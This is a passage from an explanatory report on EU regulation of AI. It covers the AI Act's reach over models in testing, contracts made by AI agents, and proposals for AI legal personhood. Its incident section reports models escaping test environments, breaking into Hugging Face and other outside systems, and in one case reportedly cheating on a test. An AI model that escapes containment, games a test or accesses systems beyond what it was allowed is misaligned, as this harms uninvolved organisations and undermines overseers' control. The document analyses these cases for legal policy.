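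| Trains and tests a model with systemic risk, then sells it in the EU | Yes, and the Commission says the duties go back to the start of pre-training |
| Loses control of an unreleased model during a test | Lawyers disagree |

### The incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were trying to cheat on the test, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The breach affected Hugging Face customers in the EU, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny summarised in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

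Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing, and attributed this to a misconfiguration. In August, OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, a company that tests models for it, had made a similar mistake by connecting OpenAI's agents to the internet (Reuters). In September, Google said that Gemini had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test after misidentifying them as part of the exercise.

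Two other OpenAI incidents are harder to classify. In May, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, which distributes software packages. In September, the Commission confirmed receiving a report about OpenAI agents taking over a German website, according to AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026).

The known victims are mostly organisations, and the companies' disclosures leave it unclear how much damage those victims suffered. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI said the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour. That may be true of public announcements, but the EU has rules on reporting serious incidents to the authorities. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on the May incident.

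This suggests that the Commission already thinks some of the Act's duties apply to testing, because OpenAI would have had nothing to report if the Act did not apply at all before a model left the laboratory.

### Does an escape count as reaching the market?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as the company putting it into service.

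An unnamed Commission official took a different view, saying the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the case of Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Scannell has the better argument here. The comparison explains why somebody should regulate the test, but it doesn't show that the AI Act does. Putting a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and OpenAI was not supplying anything to Hugging Face when its agents broke in. If harm to an EU business were enough to bring a test under the Act, Article 2(8), which exempts testing before a model reaches the market, would cover only tests that caused no such harm.

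The Commission has a stronger argument that doesn't require treating the escape as a sale. If the company later sells the tested model in the EU, or already uses it there in its own systems, the Act applies to the model. The Commission can then ask whether the company assessed the risk of losing control of the model during development, as it had to do throughout the lifecycle. The escape would be evidence of a poor risk assessment. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter described a similar theory to Bloomberg.

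This argument depends on facts that are not yet clear. Euronews says the models were not yet on the EU market when they were tested, but Stan identifies one of the two models in the Hugging Face case as OpenAI's "flagship Sol". If Sol was already available in the EU, Article 2(8) would not protect OpenAI, because that article covers only testing before release. If a company never sells or uses the model in the EU, the argument fails, and the Act probably does not cover the escape.

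OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The duties themselves had applied to new models for a year, but OpenAI could also argue that the Commission can't fine it for a failure that ended before the power to fine took effect.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on the AI Office's powers over models still in testing. He sees a related problem in the Product Liability Directive, because manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. This is a reasonable defence if thieves steal a robot from a warehouse. When an agent leaves by itself, Gori asks, is it enough that the company didn't want this to happen, or should regulators look at what the company did to prevent it? The second approach seems better, since otherwise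 a company could benefit from having built a model it could not contain.

### What the Commission has asked

The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office's powers over model providers took effect two days later. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists evaluating models before release among these powers, though the disagreement over Article 2(8) makes that less certain. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff at the time.

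On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, adds that the office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These channels could be particularly useful for incidents inside a laboratory, which outsiders may never hear about.

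More than 30 providers received the requests, according to Agence Europe, so the evaluation unit had about one person per provider. Not all of them have models that need close examination, though.

The requests covered security, independent testing and how providers monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't escape. That question concerns testing, regardless of how the dispute over Article 2(8) is resolved.

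The Commission's public statements were firmer than its actions. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he also said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. A recall would not help much with an unreleased model, because no customers have it yet.

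By October, OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents. It found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked for further details in November:

- how many incidents there had been;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices;
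- whether new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The last question matters because the Commission may otherwise hear only about the incidents that companies notice. Its panel of independent scientists had already warned that many incidents might be going unreported.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. Stanciuc reports that the Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. As of 6 December, it had not announced any finding or fine against either company.

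### Full enforcement or restraint?

In November, the non-profits The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter to the European Council, where the EU's heads of government meet. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They asked for full enforcement of the Act and the Code, with the information requests followed where necessary by evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

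The signatories also pointed out that the strictest duties rely on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check these declarations, including how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in tests. Uuk reports that they also support a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

Their point about verification is stronger than their call for sanctions. The Commission can't sensibly decide whether to fine a company until it knows what happened, and so far much of its information comes from the companies themselves. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, also thinks the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but wants it to have more resources and political backing.

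Regulators have a reasonable case for restraint. Several of the incidents happened because companies were testing whether their models could carry out cyberattacks, and regulators want them to find this out. If every accident in such a test leads to a fine, companies may run fewer tests or look less carefully for accidents. The companies have also made some changes themselves. Anthropic added safeguards before it resumed outside cybersecurity testing, and OpenAI promised to work with other laboratories and national AI institutes on safer ways to run high-risk tests. A fine based on a weak reading of Article 2(8) could also fail in court, which would make later cases harder.

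This is a good reason to treat a prompt, complete report more leniently than a late one, but not to leave everything to the companies, given that OpenAI did not report the May incident. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools, but he points out that a provider can say it has fixed the problem, or has shut the model down and switched to another. He suggested to Soares that regulators clarify what safeguards they can require, possibly including limits on a model's internet access until the company has fixed its safety problems. Unlike a recall, such a limit could prevent another escape.

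The Commission can impose this on a model that the Act already covers. For a model that never leaves the company, the Parliament and the Council would probably have to amend Article 2(8). They could keep the exclusion for ordinary research but require developers of the most capable models to contain them during tests and report any escape. Socialist and Green members have instead focused on new liability rules, which would help victims recover their losses but would not give the AI Office power over the tests.

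## Would legal personhood close any of the gaps?

In recital AG of the 2017 resolution, the Parliament raised the problem of contracts that machines make, which product-safety law hardly touches. This problem has become practical now that AI agents book hotels and order goods.

### Whom does an agent's contract bind?

A contract made by an AI agent usually binds the person who uses the agent. The EU's E-Commerce Directive requires member states to allow electronic contracts, but Hacker and Holweg (2026) point out in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that the Directive has no general rule for systems that replace a human in making an agreement. National contract law fills the gap, and under it the effect of a statement depends largely on how it appears to the other party. When Elena's agent booked a room in July for €2,400, instead of one in June for at most €600, the hotel received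 an ordinary booking in her name. She is therefore normally bound by the booking, although she never saw it. The contract is between Elena and the hotel, and the agent doesn't need to be a party to it.

After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about fares for bereaved travellers, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity "responsible for its own actions", according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce*. A tribunal in British Columbia treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline's argument would have been more plausible if chatbots were legal persons. It might still have failed, because employers are often liable for what their employees do, even though employees are legal persons.

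Attribution is harder to defend when the agent makes a mistake. National laws differ on when a wrong price or an unintended acceptance releases the user from a contract. A visitor to a Chevrolet dealer's website manipulated the chatbot into accepting an absurd offer, and few courts would likely let someone profit from such a trick. Elena's case is harder because the hotel did nothing wrong. Her €600 limit doesn't help her, since the hotel couldn't see it. German company law similarly protects outsiders. A company can forbid its director to sign large contracts, but the ban generally doesn't affect a supplier who deals with the director.

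If the hotel also uses an agent, perhaps no person on either side has read the booking. The rules on mistakes often depend on what the other party knew or should have known, and it is unclear whose knowledge counts in that situation. In a Singapore case about trades between cryptocurrency programs, the exchange Quoine argued that a program's knowledge should count as its user's, but the court looked at what the programmer had known. That works for a program with fixed rules, but the developer of a language model knows nothing about Elena's booking.

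### Proposals for contract law

Hacker and Holweg want an EU regime, possibly an optional one, for contracts made by AI agents. A contract would be valid even if no human had reviewed it. It would bind the agent's user unless the other side acted in bad faith or the agent had obviously exceeded its authority. Some contracts, such as those selling a company's core assets or committing it to more than €1 million, would be prohibited for agents or require extra safeguards. For other contracts, the user would choose a standard level of authority. The agent would show this level to humans as a traffic-light colour and to other machines as a digital certificate.

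If Elena's agent had carried a certificate with a €600 limit, the hotel's system could have rejected the booking. If the system had accepted it anyway, the booking would not have bound her. This is probably the best proposal for dealings between two agents, because one machine can check the other's limits without anyone asking what either of them knew. But hotels and agents would have to use the same kind of certificate. The certificate also would not have helped Elena if the agent had booked the wrong month for €590, because that booking would have been within its authority.

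Elena would have more protection under the *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, which the European Law Institute, an independent body of lawyers, adopted in 2025. An agent's actions would normally bind the consumer, but not if the agent departed from what the consumer could reasonably expect. Elena might then escape the booking even though the hotel could not have known about her limit. The *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) reports that Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned whether this was fair to traders. Dirk Staudenmayer, a Commission official, praised the project but thought some of the rules might go too far and hold back innovation.

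The model rules also require suppliers to let consumers confirm or object to what the agent proposes, unless consumers can opt out of using the agent entirely. A confirmation step seems to protect Elena better, because it prevents the bad booking instead of moving the loss to the hotel.

For contracts between businesses, the institute is working with UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law. Under UNCITRAL's 2024 model law, a user can't deny that a system's action is attributable to them merely because the result was unexpected, but the parties may agree on their own procedure for attribution. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, a working draft by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), offers several such procedures. Under one, a business would be bound by an unexpected outcome unless it promptly notified the other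 side. The parties would also have to define "unexpected", for example as anything outside the settings the user gave the system.

These terms should suit companies that trade with each other regularly, or that trade on a platform whose conditions include them. They won't help two agents that meet once on the open internet.

Consumer law requires online buyers to explicitly acknowledge the duty to pay, typically by clicking a button. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, Busch (2026) finds it unclear whether an agent can do this for them. Busch, who helped write the institute's model rules, considers this one of the most urgent gaps, along with the lack of clear EU rules on whether agents' contracts are valid. One suggestion is to require a human to confirm purchases above a certain value.

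These proposals all treat the agent as a tool or a representative, not a legal person. The concern about contract law in Recital AG was justified, but rather than personhood, the law needs better rules on when an agent can bind its user.

### The new case for a legal status

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Joel Leibo and three co-authors, mostly at Google DeepMind, makes the most developed recent argument for giving some agents a status of their own. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate.

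Their hardest case is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, the victim may find nobody to sue. They compare the agent to a ship, which a court can arrest even if its owners are abroad or hide behind other companies. If the owners don't appear, the court can sell the ship to pay the claim. Similarly, a court could seize an agent's money or its registered right to do business.

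They think the obvious alternative, a rule that every agent must have a responsible human or company, would fail. Owners can die or hide, and those whom victims do find can argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did. Strict liability easily solves the second problem by making that argument irrelevant, but owners who die or hide are a more serious problem.

But personhood doesn't solve it very well either. A ship is valuable and can't copy itself, whereas an agent under sanctions might start again as a copy with new credentials. Leibo and colleagues recognise this and propose that agents be registered and that model developers refuse to serve unregistered ones. They also suggest a "digital *peculium*", capital or insurance that an agent must have to cover the damage it may cause. But if developers can refuse unregistered agents, they can also refuse agents that have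 no owner or insurer, so the same checks would make the simpler rule work. If an agent evades those checks, a statute could let victims claim against its account without making it a person.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) have a different aim, which is to make conflict between humans and advanced AIs less likely. They argue that the law should therefore let these AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Without such rights, they think, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Trade could change this by giving each side something to lose. Suppose an AI could gain 50 by seizing human property once, or 2 a year by trading. If it values later gains as much as earlier ones, trade is worth more if it lasts longer than 25 years.

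The argument is much weaker if the AI can soon make whatever humans would sell it, or if it wants something that money can't buy. Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights are "not a panacea" and consider imposing duties directly on AIs as well. Their proposal concerns AIs with goals of their own, so it gives little reason to make a hotel-booking agent a legal person today.

### Accountability and an AI's own interests

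Salib and Goldstein base their case for AI rights on human safety, not on the welfare of AIs. In their view, a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the protection many animals have, would do little to prevent conflict. Someone who thinks AIs can suffer might still want that right for the AIs' sake, but that is a separate question from who pays for accidents. Austria's civil code, for instance, states that animals are not things and that special laws protect them, but a dog that bites someone does not owe the victim compensation.

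Leibo and colleagues also separate the two questions. They imagine a family that has spent decades with an AI trained on a late grandmother's diaries and messages. The family might want the law to protect the AI from deletion because of what it means to them, whether or not it feels anything. Such protection would give the AI a kind of right, but it would not compensate an injured person.

Pizzetti (2025), in *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood*, suggests a status between person and thing, called "legal agentivity", that could give the most advanced robots a few rights and responsibilities, but never human dignity. Pizzetti presents this as speculation and doesn't think the EU needs it now. Pizzetti also asks who would give the robot the money to meet its obligations.

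### Personhood against the alternatives

The table compares personhood with four measures that do not require it, and shows each measure as if legislators had adopted it alone. Insurance and a fund share a column because both supply money.

| Gap | Personhood | Compulsory insurance or a fund | Registration | Strict liability for operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can trace the cause inside the system | One defendant, perhaps without money | Can pay without a finding of fault, if the law says so | Shows whom to contact | One defendant, with no need to prove fault |
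| The agent has no assets | No help | Pays up to its limit | No money, unless it requires insurance | Reaches the operator's assets |
| The loss is purely financial | No help unless the law covers such losses | Pays if the policy or fund covers them | No help | Pays if the law covers them |
| A model does harm before release | Might shield the developer | Pays if it covers testing | Could identify the test | Makes the developer pay, if it counts as the operator |
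| Several agents cause harm together | More defendants | A shared fund could pay | Shows which agents took part | Needs a rule for dividing the loss |

**An untraceable cause** is the strongest case for personhood, for the reason Wagner gave. If the office agent in Ghent and its three smaller agents cost a supplier money, personhood would let the supplier bring a single claim. But lawmakers would still have to define when the system is liable, and the supplier would still have to link the system to the loss. Strict liability for the furniture company would also give the supplier a single defendant, probably one with more money.

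Personhood can worsen the problem of **an agent without assets**. Suppose the law requires every agent to hold €10,000, and a company runs 100 agents as separate legal persons. The company has set aside €1 million, but somebody who loses €250,000 because of one agent can collect only €10,000. If the company were liable and kept the same €1 million, it could pay the whole claim. Legislators could make the company liable alongside its agents, but then the victim would have little reason to sue the agent. Insurance coverage is also limited, but an insurer can spread a large loss over many customers.

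Elena's **purely financial loss** falls outside the 2024 Product Liability Directive, and giving her agent legal personality would not change that. She could recover her €2,400 from the agent only if another law covered the loss and the agent had the money. A new rule could make the company that sold the agent strictly liable for financial losses. Legislators have reason to be careful because one faulty price can cost thousands of people money at once, but they could limit the rule to the company's own customers. In Elena's case, the contract proposals would be cheaper because they could stop the booking from going through.

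Legal personhood would not close the gap on **harm before release**, because victims can already identify the developer as a defendant. When AI models broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026, it was soon clear who had developed them. A separate legal status would only have given the developers a chance to argue that the software was responsible, as Air Canada did about its chatbot. Strict liability for testing, with compulsory insurance, would help victims more. Neither measure would regulate the tests themselves.

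Harm involving **several interacting agents** is the hardest case for every measure. In the recruitment example, other people's agents pushed an honest applicant down the list. If those agents were legal persons, the applicant would have many defendants, but none of them has clearly done anything wrong. Leibo and colleagues suggest that agents could have duties to monitor one another, with sanctions for a whole group if they fail. This might encourage caution, but it could also punish agents that could not have prevented the harm. Registration would at least let an investigator work out which agents dealt with each other. A fund could pay for measurable losses, but the loss from a lower place on a list is hard to value.

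Personhood might still be convenient for a useful agent that has money but no traceable owner. Nobody seems to have shown that such agents are common, and even in those cases a claim against the agent's account would be enough to pay a victim.

### Has the EU reopened the question?

No EU institution appears to have revived the proposal for robot personhood by December 2026. Pizzetti reviewed the official documents in 2025 and concluded that the EU was not moving towards electronic personality. In May 2017, the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups, had already rejected any legal status for robots or AI because of an "unacceptable risk of moral hazard". The Parliament turned against the idea in 2020 and has not reversed its position since. Even the socialist and Green members who demanded new liability rules in October 2026 wanted companies,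 not their AI agents, to pay.

The Commission is working on contracts instead. Busch, a member of its expert group on AI contracting, says the group is preparing model terms that will draw on the UNCITRAL model law. Under that law, an automated system's actions are attributed by default to whoever uses it.

Outside the EU, Albania went further in September 2025 by appointing an AI system called Diella as a minister. Pizzetti notes that Albanian ministers must be eligible for parliament, which requires them to be adult citizens, so the appointment might imply that Diella is a legal person. But the presidential decree leaves full legal and political responsibility for Diella with the prime minister, Edi Rama.
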